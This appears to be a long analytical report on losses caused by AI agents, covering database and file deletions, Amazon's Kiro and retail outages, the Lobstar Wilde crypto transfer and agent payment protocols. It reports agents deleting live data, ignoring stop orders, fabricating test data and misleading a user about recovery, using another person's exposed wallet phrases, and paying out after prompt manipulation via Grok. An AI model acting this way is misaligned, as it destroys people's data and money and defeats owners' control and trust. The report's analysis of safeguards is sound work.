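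That was false. Accounts differ on who recovered the data. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin did it manually, while an interview article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. In the engineer Jack Vanlightly's account, which fits both, Lemkin ignored the agent's advice and ran Replit's rollback feature himself. Replit had built the feature for this purpose, and The Stack reported that its chief executive, Amjad Masad, described it as a one-click restore. The recovery was possible by design, but it was lucky that Lemkin tried it, because a less stubborn customer might have believed the agent and started again from nothing.

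A user of Antigravity, Google's programming agent, fared worse in late 2025. The user wanted the agent to clear one project's temporary files, but it ran the deletion on the top level of the D: drive and erased the whole partition. The command bypassed the Windows recycle bin, which Microsoft designed to protect against accidental deletion. The user said that recovery software failed to restore pictures and videos. Such software looks for deleted files that the computer hasn't yet overwritten, so recovery would have depended mostly on luck.

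The emails are the mildest case. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, connected the personal assistant OpenClaw to her Gmail account after it had worked properly on a test account. It began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and carried on when she told it to stop, according to Channel 24's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in its bin for 30 days, and archiving only removes messages from the inbox. Yue could therefore probably get most of them back herself, and the bin was a much stronger protection than her commands to stop.

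These cases suggest that recovery depends less on the model than on the system it is working in. Gmail has an undo because accidental deletions are common, but a command typed on a personal computer often can't be undone because its developers assumed that anyone typing it meant to.

### Looking for a permanent loss

At least one later report describes a large loss that nobody reversed, though the victim was an individual. In September 2026 a developer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to repair a set of tools for analysing financial options, and to work on copies. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test copy of the project, which contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live files. The agent wrote a clean-up script that followed some of the links and removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, 48,218 of them live. TechRadar's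 *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* recounts the incident from the developer's since-deleted post.

The project's version history was on the same machine, and the script destroyed most of it too. The index survived, so the developer had the names of thousands of files but not their contents. A copy on GitHub or another remote service would have saved whatever the developer had uploaded. PocketOS had the same weakness, but its host had a spare copy.

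A well-documented permanent loss at an organisation is harder to find. The best-known candidate is a season of the Swedish reality show The Challenge Sverige, which disappeared in October 2026 after the production company Mastiff had finished editing it. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that Mastiff had let an AI agent onto its server and that the agent erased the season, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The premiere moved from 22 November to 2027.

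The broadcaster, TV4, changed its account over the course of the day. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that TV4 first said it knew of no AI involvement, then said no agent had acted independently, and by mid-afternoon blamed human error at Mastiff. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the last statement gave the result of TV4's own investigation, which found no AI involvement. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, had separately told Aftonbladet that the problem was a failed backup. A changing account can be suspicious, but early confusion is also normal, and the case against the agent is too weak to count because it rests on anonymous sources.

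Even if an agent had caused it, Mastiff's loss wouldn't have met the second warning sign, damage that outlasts backups, because too few people or firms owned the data. The raw footage also survived, so the loss counts as recoverable, even though making the season again would take Mastiff several hundred days of work.

### Errors older than the backups

These deletions were at least all noticed quickly. An agent can also damage data without deleting anything, and ordinary backups are much worse at dealing with that kind of damage.

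Suppose a car rental firm asks an agent to merge duplicate customer records. The agent makes 6,000 merges, 120 of which join two different people who share a name. Nothing crashes, and the firm discovers the errors only on day 45, after a customer is billed for damage to a car he never rented. The firm makes a backup every day and keeps each one for 30 days, so its oldest backup is from day 15. That backup and every later one contain all 120 errors. The last clean backup expired around day 30.

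None of the protections in the table helps by itself. A copy that nobody can alter also preserves the bad merges, and delayed deletion doesn't help because there is no deletion to delay. Whether the firm can undo the merges depends on the length of the recovery window. If the firm makes a copy every *i* days and keeps each for *R* days, the last clean copy may already be *i* days old when the agent makes its mistake. The firm can be sure of still having that copy only if it notices the mistake within *R* − *i* days.

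According to Railway's *Backups*, the company keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups (made every 30 days) for 89 days. A customer with only daily backups can count on 5 days to notice an error. Weekly backups give 20 days and monthly backups give 59, so only a customer with monthly backups could be sure of having a clean copy on day 45.

Even then, the firm can't simply restore the clean copy. If it takes 200 bookings a day, going back to the moment before the merges would discard 9,000 genuine bookings, and probably more, since the clean copy is likely to be older than that. Point-in-time recovery has the same drawback, because it replays every change up to a chosen moment and normally can't skip the bad merges and keep the later bookings. The firm would have to use the old copy as a reference, separate the 120 pairs of customers and assign their later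 bookings by hand. At an hour per pair, this would take one person three weeks. Without the old copy, staff would first have to find out which of the 6,000 merges were wrong.

The Replit case had a hint of this problem. The agent there also reportedly fabricated test results and data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. People would quickly notice an empty table, but they might miss plausible invented names for weeks while the backups of the real names expired.

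Silent corruption is also less likely to become news than a nine-second deletion. A firm that discovers 120 corrupted records may never find out that an agent caused them, and has little reason to tell anyone if it does. So the lack of well-known cases is only weak evidence that the problem is rare.

### Design or luck

The optimists have a good case on the deletion itself. Railway returned the data within about three days and then closed the gap for all its customers. It used a method that companies have relied on for years and that doesn't depend on better models. Replit responded similarly in 2025, when it began separating customers' test databases from their live ones. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of adaptation.

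But the lesson did not spread widely. Nine months after Replit's accident, an agent built on a different model deleted a live database at a different host, again during what was supposed to be a harmless task. Each company fixed its own product after its own accident. If every host has to have an accident before it learns, there will be many more such deletions, some of them at hosts that keep no spare copy.

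The pessimists' main point is that PocketOS was saved by a copy it didn't know existed. Railway deserves some credit for this, because it had paid to keep backups for disasters it couldn't foresee. But Crane was lucky, since he hadn't arranged the copy and couldn't restore it himself, and for more than 30 hours Railway couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. Without the copy, the incident might well have met the second warning sign, because three months of reservations at rental firms across the country could easily involve more than the threshold of 1,000 people.

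The recoveries at Replit and PocketOS are weak evidence of how the next case will end. If half of all such deletions were permanent, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the data in both cases would be recovered.

PocketOS's loss turned out to be limited, but a failure is bounded only if somebody can identify the limit. On the afternoon of 24 April, the only limit Crane could have identified was a three-month-old backup.

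## Amazon's Kiro outage: an agent with authority over live infrastructure

In mid-December 2025, an AI agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS) reportedly deleted part of a live system, and a service that customers used went down for about 13 hours. AWS has far more experience of controlling who can change live systems than PocketOS, a small firm that had left a powerful token in a file. AWS is the largest cloud company. TechTarget's *If technology breaks, can you keep your business running?* cites Gartner's estimate that it received 37.7% of all spending on rented computing infrastructure in 2024.

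### The press account and Amazon's reply

The agent was Kiro, Amazon's own coding tool. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with it, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the servers, settings and permissions that a service runs on. Engineers often delete a test environment and rebuild it from a script, which can be quicker than finding the fault. Deleting a live environment takes the service down until the new one works.

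Amazon published a rebuttal the next day, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, went down, and only in one of 39 regions. Amazon calls the interruption brief, without saying how long it lasted, and says it received no customer inquiries about it. It also told reporters that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence, that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools.

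The Financial Times's sources described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. An Amazon spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in the company, not at AWS.

Amazon's and the Financial Times's accounts of the December outage differ less than their tone suggests. Amazon accepts that an AI tool played some part, and the newspaper reported Amazon's view that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". They disagree about which of these to call the cause. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But if the newspaper's sources are right, nobody asked for this deletion, which sets the outage apart from Knight Capital's loss.

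Amazon's explanation is also not very reassuring, because if the permissions were broader than expected, the people responsible didn't know what the agent could reach. The damage stayed within one minor service in one region, but Amazon has not said whether the same permissions would have let Kiro delete something more important.

### Inherited permissions

A program usually runs with the permissions of the person who starts it. This is reasonable when the program does only what that person tells it to. According to the Financial Times, Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave them the same permissions. In both incidents, the engineers could make changes without a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required.

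Companies use two-person rules because a second person may notice what the first missed. They tend to exempt some engineers, for example so that someone can repair a broken system at night without waking a colleague. The exemption depends on trust in the engineer's judgement, but a computer can check only the role attached to a credential, so an agent that uses the credential gets the exemption too.

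*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kiro inherited the engineer's place in a decision process along with the engineer's permissions. The engineer's standing satisfied a rule meant to make two people think about a change, although the engineer was no longer making the decision. The change may therefore have gone through without anyone having thought about it.

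An agent exempt from review would be more dangerous than an engineer with the same exemption and error rate, because it would make more unreviewed changes. Suppose an engineer makes 5 unreviewed changes a week, and one such change in 10,000 takes down a service. The engineer would cause an outage about once every 38 years, while an agent making 500 changes a week at the same error rate would cause one about every 20 weeks. A company that had watched the engineer work safely for a decade would have no reason to expect outages that often.

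Giving the agent its own account helps, but a similar problem can remain. If the agent proposes a change and the engineer who started it approves, the approval system records two names even though only one person has reviewed the change. That review may be cursory, since Wang and colleagues note that approval steps can become a formality. Amazon says that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, but users can configure which actions it may take. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention".

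Amazon responded by training its staff and requiring peer review for access to live systems. The review should help if the reviewer is someone other than the agent's operator. Giving the agent a credential that doesn't allow it to delete live environments would be a firmer limit.

### Amazon's retail outages of March 2026

A similar argument followed the next month over Amazon's online shop. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On 5 March it lost 6.3 million more. NDTV attributes these figures to internal documents that Business Insider reported on. According to the documents, Amazon's AI tool Q helped trigger the first outage, and the second was caused by a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process.

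Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that Amazon had four severe incidents in a week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from seeing prices, accessing their accounts or checking out. An internal document prepared for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times, which saw both versions of the document, reported that this reference had been removed before the meeting. CNBC also saw the original wording, according to Fortune (2026).

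Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

The denial and the deleted wording could both be accurate. An engineer who follows an AI tool's advice is making an AI-assisted change, even if a person writes all the code. Amazon's statement is about outages in a single week, whereas the document described a trend over at least five months. Amazon could resolve much of this discrepancy by disclosing the earlier incidents, but it has little reason to, since it sells AI agents.

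The rules that followed are also in dispute. Tom's Hardware reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes before they went live, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, the company imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. NDTV reports that engineers working on these systems had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal tool and pass automated reliability checks. Such rules are sensible whichever account of AI's role is correct, because the larger outage came from a change that had skipped the approval process.

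Neither outage was clearly an agent's failure. In the incident with the wiki, which may have been the 2 March outage, an engineer took the decisive step, acting on bad advice. The documents don't link the much larger loss on 5 March to AI.

### The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026

The Amazon disputes concerned one company, whose staff knew which tools they had used. In November, a series of failures at unrelated organisations led many people to suspect AI on much less evidence. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes the outages. The US government said there was no indication that they were linked or that cybercriminals had caused them. Microsoft ruled out AI and agents as the origin of its outage, according to an earlier version of the article, the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could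 AI make them the new normal?* (2026). Both versions and Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026) give the following causes.

| Outage | Published cause | Link to flaws that AI found |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 11 November | A hidden defect in a network fix, combined with a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity | Unknown; Microsoft began installing the fix in the summer and hasn't said what it was for |
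| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | A new router flooded the air traffic control network while a contractor was replacing copper lines | None apparent |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug that affected internal hardware | None stated |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | None stated |
| National Security Agency (NSA), 17 November | A software patch during scheduled maintenance | Yes, according to the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton |

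The indirect link is through security patches. AI tools find software flaws much faster than people used to. Microsoft's November release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. Attackers may start exploiting a flaw within days of its disclosure, so companies hurry to install the fixes. Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security says in The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that many other programs need, so a faulty patch can take down much more than the program it was meant to protect.

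The NSA did its patching after AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Clayton said that some systems had not come back up afterward. His statement is good evidence that patching caused one of the five outages in the table. The evidence for the other four is mostly that they happened in the same week.

It is also unclear how bad the outages were. Rob Karas of the US cybersecurity agency CISA compared that period's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). But the researcher Rohit Krishnan found that the period was probably the worst run of technology outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026). Both could be right, because a fairly ordinary number of failures can disrupt far more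 people than usual if they happen at Microsoft and in air traffic control.

T.J. Marlin, who runs the AI company Guardrail Technologies, argued in the Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) that so many systems were statistically unlikely to fail together by coincidence, and suggested a shared cause, possibly AI. That seems too strong, because thirteen years contain about 676 weeks and one of them has to be the worst. Herbert Lin of Stanford was more careful in the same article, calling a common agent behind the failures very unlikely but impossible to rule out.

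None of this is evidence that an agent caused a large loss. An AI tool can find a flaw without installing the patch, and people can break systems on their own by installing patches too quickly. AI may still have made the outages more likely, but the first warning sign is met only if an agent took the decisive step.

### Telling whether an agent did it

A system's log typically records which account made a change. If an agent uses an engineer's credentials, the log may show only the engineer's name, so inherited permissions can both make an outage possible and hide the agent's part in it. To establish that part, investigators need the agent's record of its tool calls and of what a person approved. Outsiders rarely see such records. For the Kiro outage, they have conflicting versions from anonymous employees and from Amazon, which sells Kiro, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* simply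 records both.

It also helps to decide in advance which losses count towards the first warning sign. A loss should count if the agent both chose and carried out the damaging action, even if a person had set its permissions badly. Otherwise people could call almost any agent accident a user error, because somebody always gave the agent its access. Kiro's outage fits this rule if the press account is right, but it was far too small to meet the threshold. The rule excludes losses caused by an engineer following an AI tool's bad advice, or by staff installing a faulty patch for a flaw that AI found.

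### Power, water, telecoms and hospitals

As of December 2026, there seems to be no credible public report of an AI agent causing a serious outage in power, water, telecoms or hospitals. This is only modestly reassuring, because such an outage might be reported publicly as a configuration error, and agents may not yet have much authority in these sectors.

Telecoms companies are among those giving AI systems more authority over live infrastructure. Telstra, the Australian phone company, has an AI system called SmartFix that diagnoses broadband faults and reboots customers' modems. It resolved close to 7,000 problems a day in the 2025 financial year, according to ChannelNews' *Telstra Uses AI To Quietly Fix Thousands Of Internet Problems Daily*. A mistaken reboot cuts off one household for a few minutes, so each error does limited harm, but a fault that rebooted every modem at once would do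 much more. In 2026 Telstra also tested, in a live environment, a system with authority much closer to Kiro's. It moves critical network applications to healthy machines during an outage, according to its supplier, Red Hat.

The closest thing to an accident in this sector dates from early 2018 and is thinly sourced. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 194*, an incident-management bot at an Australian telecoms company kept sending technicians out by mistake, and staff reportedly tried and failed to stop it. The mistakes allegedly cost millions, but no one lost service.

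Gartner's Wam Voster predicts that misconfigured AI will shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, according to Computertrends' *Chybující AI?*. In one of the article's examples, a forecasting model on a power grid misclassifies rising demand as instability and disconnects whole regions. Voster recommends an override that only authorised operators can use. His prediction is specific enough to test, but it covers any misconfigured AI, so it could come true without involving an agent.

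### What would reach $100 million

No plausible estimate for 13 hours without a billing tool comes near the $100 million threshold for the first warning sign.

An outage of a core cloud service could easily meet the threshold. On 20 October 2025, an AWS outage affected thousands of customers, and analysts at CyberCube estimated the insured loss at $38 million to $581 million, according to TechTarget. Insured losses are only part of the total. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that AWS blamed a bug in its automation software. If an agent had deleted the system that failed that day, the loss might well have met the threshold.

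A national phone network is another candidate. When the Australian operator Optus failed in 2023, without any agent involved, the outage affected an estimated 400,000 small businesses, according to the Parliament of Australia's *The Optus network outage*. If each business lost $250 on average, the total would be $100 million. The 6.3 million orders lost by Amazon's shop would add up to the same amount if they averaged about $16 each, although some of those customers presumably bought the same things a day later.

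The first warning sign also requires a company filing, court, regulator or insurer to confirm the sum, which could be the harder condition to meet. Cloud providers usually compensate customers with small credits, so customers bear most of the cost. If an agent's mistake cost 2,000 companies $50,000 each, the losses would total $100 million, but few of those companies would have to report a loss that small.

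## Lobstar Wilde: a trading agent that sent away its holdings

Unlike the agents at PocketOS and Amazon, which could delete live systems, Lobstar Wilde was an experimental trading agent that could spend money. On 22 February 2026, a stranger asked it for about $320, and it sent him cryptocurrency with a market value of roughly $250,000 in a transfer that nobody could cancel.

### A forgotten gift

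Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, built the agent on OpenClaw, the assistant that deleted Summer Yue's emails. He gave it an account on X and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain (a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly). He told it to turn the money into $1 million and make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, he also advised other developers to shape an agent's personality and avoid telling it what not to do.

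Strangers soon created a joke currency called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour. They gave its wallet about 5% of all the tokens, plus a fee from every trade. When people begged it for money on X, the agent routinely bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, sent them the tokens and posted a mocking reply.

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained what went wrong in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent made a tool call with a name that exceeded the model provider's 200-character limit. The provider then rejected every request containing that conversation, so the agent stopped working. Before shortening a long conversation, OpenClaw normally has the model save important facts to a file. But this conversation crashed before reaching that point, and Pash had to start a new one.

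The agent's files survived, and it read its old conversations to catch up. They showed it its routine with beggars, but it didn't learn that its wallet already held 52 million LOBSTAR. Then an X user called treasure David wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and checked its balance only afterwards. It mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent all of it, which was 52,439,283 tokens according to Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*.

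Some reports blame a misplaced decimal point instead. In that version, the agent intended to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times too many. ForkLog (2026) reports this explanation as another X user's suggestion, while MEXC's *SOL AI bot misfires, sends $250k LOBSTAR, holder nets ~$6k* (2026) presents it as the cause. The figure of 52,439 isn't independent evidence, because it is the amount sent divided by a thousand. A misplaced decimal point wouldn't explain why the agent sent exactly what it had, unless the number it misread was its balance, in which case the two explanations could both be right. The dollar values roughly fit an error of a thousandfold, since $250,000 is nearly 800 times $320.

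Pash's explanation is more convincing because he had access to the agent's records and it explains the amount without relying on coincidence. But he is the only source for what happened inside the agent, and the publicity brought the agent's wallet a lot of money. Some traders suspected a stunt. The blockchain confirms that the tokens moved but doesn't show the reason for the transfer.

### What the tokens were worth

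Published figures for the loss vary widely, in large part because the tokens' price rose as the story spread. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, values the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) puts them at $441,000, and Pash at roughly $450,000. They were worth almost $550,000 by the time SolanaFloor wrote about them.

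These figures are all paper values, meaning the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. Treasure David sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got only around $40,000.

The gap arises because the latest price applies to a small sale. Tokens like LOBSTAR often trade against a pool that holds both the token and some other money. A common type of pool sets its price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the amount of money stays constant. Suppose the pool held 10 million LOBSTAR and $48,000. The price would be $0.0048, which values 52.4 million tokens at about $250,000. But if someone sold all of those to the pool, it would then hold 62.4 million tokens. To keep the product constant, the pool would keep $48,000 × 10 / 62.4, or about $7,700, and pay the seller about $40,300. No seller could get more than the $48,000 in the pool, however many tokens they sold.

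The real pool's contents may have differed, and other people were probably buying at the same time. Still, $40,000 is a better estimate of what Pash could have got for the tokens that afternoon than $450,000.

Pash's out-of-pocket loss was only about $300, because the other tokens had been a gift. He says the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, thanks to trading fees and the attention. Treasure David made less than the headlines implied. He put much of his $40,000 into a new token named after him, which collapsed within minutes, and MEXC reports he ended up with a few thousand dollars.

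The people who bought LOBSTAR during the excitement may have lost the most. MEXC later listed it at about $0.0013, which would make the 52.4 million tokens worth $69,000. Those buyers' losses came from speculation, though, and the agent's mistake had briefly pushed the price up.

The case also shows that the amount an agent can lose can grow without its owner's permission. Anyone can send tokens to a wallet, and strangers had added tokens worth, on paper, five times the $50,000 Pash put in. He could reasonably have considered that $50,000 the most he had at risk.

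### Recovery windows for different payments

An agent sends cryptocurrency by signing a transfer with a private key, a secret number that controls the wallet. The computers that maintain the blockchain check only that the signature is valid and that the wallet holds enough, much as Railway checked only that PocketOS's token was valid. They then add the transfer to the shared record. Once they have confirmed it, which usually takes seconds on Solana, no bank or company has the authority to reverse it. Only someone with the recipient's key can return the tokens.

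The institutions that handle other payments keep their own records and can correct them. The time limit for corrections varies by country and by the reason for the complaint, but this is the general pattern.

| Payment | Who can reverse it | Typical recovery window |
|---|---|---|
| Card payment | The card issuer, which can reclaim the money from the merchant after a successful dispute | Weeks or months |
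| Ordinary bank transfer | The sender's bank, if it acts before the transfer settles; after that it usually needs the other bank's help, and often the recipient's consent | Hours or a few days |
| Instant bank payment | Normally nobody without the recipient's consent, although a bank may compensate some victims of fraud | Seconds |
| Confirmed blockchain transfer | The recipient | None |

An instant payment is therefore more like a blockchain transfer than a card payment. Its main advantage over a blockchain transfer is that the recipient's bank normally knows who the recipient is and can freeze the account. A court can also order somebody to return cryptocurrency, but the victim must first identify that person. A card's long dispute window doesn't guarantee a refund either, because the issuer may decide that a customer who let an agent shop has authorised its purchases.

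A blockchain wallet can still delay a transfer before sending it. Chloe describes systems that let an agent make small payments alone but require a second signature or a waiting period for larger ones. This is the same idea as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions. A delay of an hour would probably have saved Pash's tokens, since people on X alerted him soon after the transfer. Infobae's *Intentó hacer una broma a un agente IA* (2026) notes that transfer limits and staged approvals are standard at banks and in algorithmic trading.

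If the wallet had refused to send more than 1% of its LOBSTAR at once, the agent could have lost only about $2,500 on paper through this mistake. But a hundred transfers, each sending 1% of the remaining balance, would still remove 63% of the tokens, so the wallet would also need a daily limit. The wallet has to enforce these limits itself, because an agent with the private key can ignore limits that exist only in its instructions.

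Pash's own remedies are weaker. He recommends understanding what an agent loses in a reset and checking the balance before and after a transaction. These habits would make the mistake less likely but wouldn't limit how much money it could lose, and he admits that he knew about all of this beforehand and still missed it.

### Error, manipulation and theft

An earlier loss looked similar but probably had a different cause. In March 2025 somebody obtained 55.5 ether, worth about $106,000, from aixbt, an AI bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports that the bot's account posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. Its operator, known as rxbt, denied this and said an intruder had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the payment.

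The bot's own account of the loss is poor evidence. That post gave the right amount, but the bot also seems to have claimed a total of only 30 ether, and it changed its story after rxbt's denial. But rxbt had a reason to prefer the dashboard explanation, since a project can replace its keys and servers more easily than it can repair an agent that strangers can persuade to send them money. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) said that the loss was apparently either a scam or an exploit and that no detailed technical explanation was available yet. AI Incident Database's *ハッカーがAI暗号ボットAIXBTを悪用し、55 ETHを盗む* (2025) classes the cause as human and intentional, which fits both versions.

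If rxbt is right, this was ordinary theft. The intruder took over a channel the operators used to control the bot, and a simple payment program would probably have obeyed too. Better judgement by the agent might not have helped.

Manipulation requires no stolen access, because the attacker gets the agent to make the payment through messages it would normally read. In May 2026 someone used xAI's chatbot Grok to do this to Bankrbot, an agent that trades cryptocurrency on users' instructions. The attacker took about $200,000, according to The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*, and 80% of it later came back. A loss like this could count towards the first warning sign because the agent itself makes the payment, whereas a thief who copies a wallet's key doesn't need an agent.

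Nobody was trying to cause the loss in Lobstar Wilde's case. Treasure David's story was probably invented, and Chloe treats it as an example of how little effort it takes to try to trick an agent. But he asked for only 4 SOL, or about $300. His story can explain why the agent sent him that much, as it had been doing for other beggars, and the rest of the loss was the agent's own error.

The categories can be hard to apply. Later in May 2026, an attacker got into 14 wallets on the platform behind Bankrbot. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that one security expert blamed manipulation of the agent, while a victim suspected that the attacker had obtained the private keys some other way. The platform promised to repay everyone, which can cover the victims' losses only if the company has the money.

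A case from October 2026 fits none of the three categories. *OpenAI Agent Used Another Wallet's Sepolia Test Funds* (Jones, 2026) reports that an OpenAI research model ran out of money during a task and got into another person's wallet using recovery phrases that someone had exposed publicly. A recovery phrase is a list of words that gives full control of a wallet. No outsider tricked the model, and it didn't mistake the amount. The funds were on Sepolia, a test network whose currency has no real value. With real money, the same behaviour would have been more worrying than Lobstar Wilde's error, because the loss would have fallen on a stranger and a spending limit on the agent's own wallet wouldn't have prevented it.

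### The largest loss so far

As of December 2026, Lobstar Wilde's transfer seems to be the largest publicly documented financial loss from an agent's own decision, measured by paper value. The $100 million threshold for the first warning sign is 400 times that paper value of $250,000, and 2,500 times the $40,000 that the tokens sold for.

An accounting agent at a financial services company may have done slightly more damage, measured in cash. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, recounts how a corrupted ledger entry, with no attacker involved, sent the agent into a loop. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid requests to other software, which cost about $50,000, and it disrupted live transactions.

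The lending service Moonwell lost a larger sum, $1.78 million, in February 2026 through faulty code that Claude Opus 4.6 had helped to write, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026). The code undervalued an asset that borrowers had pledged, which triggered forced sales. This resembles Knight Capital's loss more than Lobstar Wilde's, because ordinary software carried out the damaging transactions. The threshold is 56 times the size of Moonwell's loss.

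Some losses have no published dollar value. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* describes an electronics company where an employee used AI to set and post prices. A mistake in the prompt put a flagship device on sale at 85% off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. If the device normally cost $1,000 and the company honoured 700 orders, the discounts would total $595,000, more than any published value for Lobstar Wilde's tokens. This is a doubtful example of an agent's own decision because the employee made the mistake, but it shows that the largest documented loss may not be the largest that has happened.

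The small sums only modestly support the optimists' view, because they partly reflect how little money people have given agents to control. Lobstar Wilde sent every LOBSTAR token it had, and the error did not depend on how many it held. If the wallet had held $100 million in an easily sold currency, with no limit on transfers, the same steps could have lost all of it.

Optimists can fairly answer that hardly anyone would give $100 million to a three-day-old agent. According to Chloe, Truth Terminal, one of the first agents to accumulate about a million dollars in assets, had a human gatekeeper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such caution as the stakes rise, though one agent is little evidence that other owners will be as careful.

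## Shopping, brokerage and banking agents: limits on spending and who bears the loss

Lobstar Wilde's wallet had no spending limit, and nobody could reverse its transfers. Most people who let an agent spend their money will use a card, a brokerage account or a bank, which can limit spending and reverse transactions. How much an agent's mistake can cost depends on who enforces the limit and how many customers the mistake affects. It also matters who pays for the losses, because they have the strongest reason to prevent more of them.

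### How an agent gets permission to pay

Online payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy". In September 2025, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) for purchases made by AI agents. It later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure logins.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes an example in which an agent buys gold sneakers after the user has left. The agent first drafts two permissions for the user to approve. One lists what it may buy (one pair of the sneakers), and the other sets the payment terms (up to $200, to one named shop, within an hour). The user reads both on a screen run by ordinary code, not a language model, and approves them with a fingerprint or a similar method, which produces two signed documents called open mandates.

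The agent then fills a cart priced at $199, and the shop signs it. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that exact cart and payment. The company that supplies the user's card details checks the payment against the signed limit and issues a payment token if it is within the limit. The shop checks the cart against the list of permitted items before it charges the token. If the shop is unsure what the user wanted, it can require the user to come back and confirm.

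The $200 limit is a real cap because ordinary software enforces it. Users can also limit the agent's total spending across several purchases, and when and how often it buys. But the agent drafts the permissions, so if it writes $2,000 instead of $200 and the user approves without reading, every later check will pass.

Companies could also misread the units of a spending limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples sets the maximum at 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company writes 20,000 to mean $200 and another reads it as dollars, the limit becomes a hundred times too high.

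OpenAI and the payments company Stripe developed a narrower scheme, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, originally for purchases inside ChatGPT. After the user chooses an item and confirms the purchase, OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment company, with a maximum charge and an expiry time based on what the user selected. The payment company returns a token, which OpenAI passes to the merchant. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits the token to a single use, for one merchant and one checkout. Merchants must also show before launch that a repeated request doesn't create a second order.

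The Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay programmes give the agent a token instead of the card number, so the cardholder can withdraw the agent's access without replacing the card.

| Scheme | What the user approves | Limits | What the merchant sees | How a dispute is decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, with the user absent | Signed conditions for a later purchase | Amount, total budget, items, shops and dates | The cart and the signed conditions on what the agent may buy | Under the payment network's rules, with the mandates as evidence |
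| OpenAI and Stripe | One particular purchase | One charge, up to a maximum, before an expiry time | An order and a payment token | The merchant handles refunds and chargebacks |
| Visa and Mastercard | An approved agent's use of a card | Conditions attached to the token | A card payment through an approved agent | Under the card network's rules |

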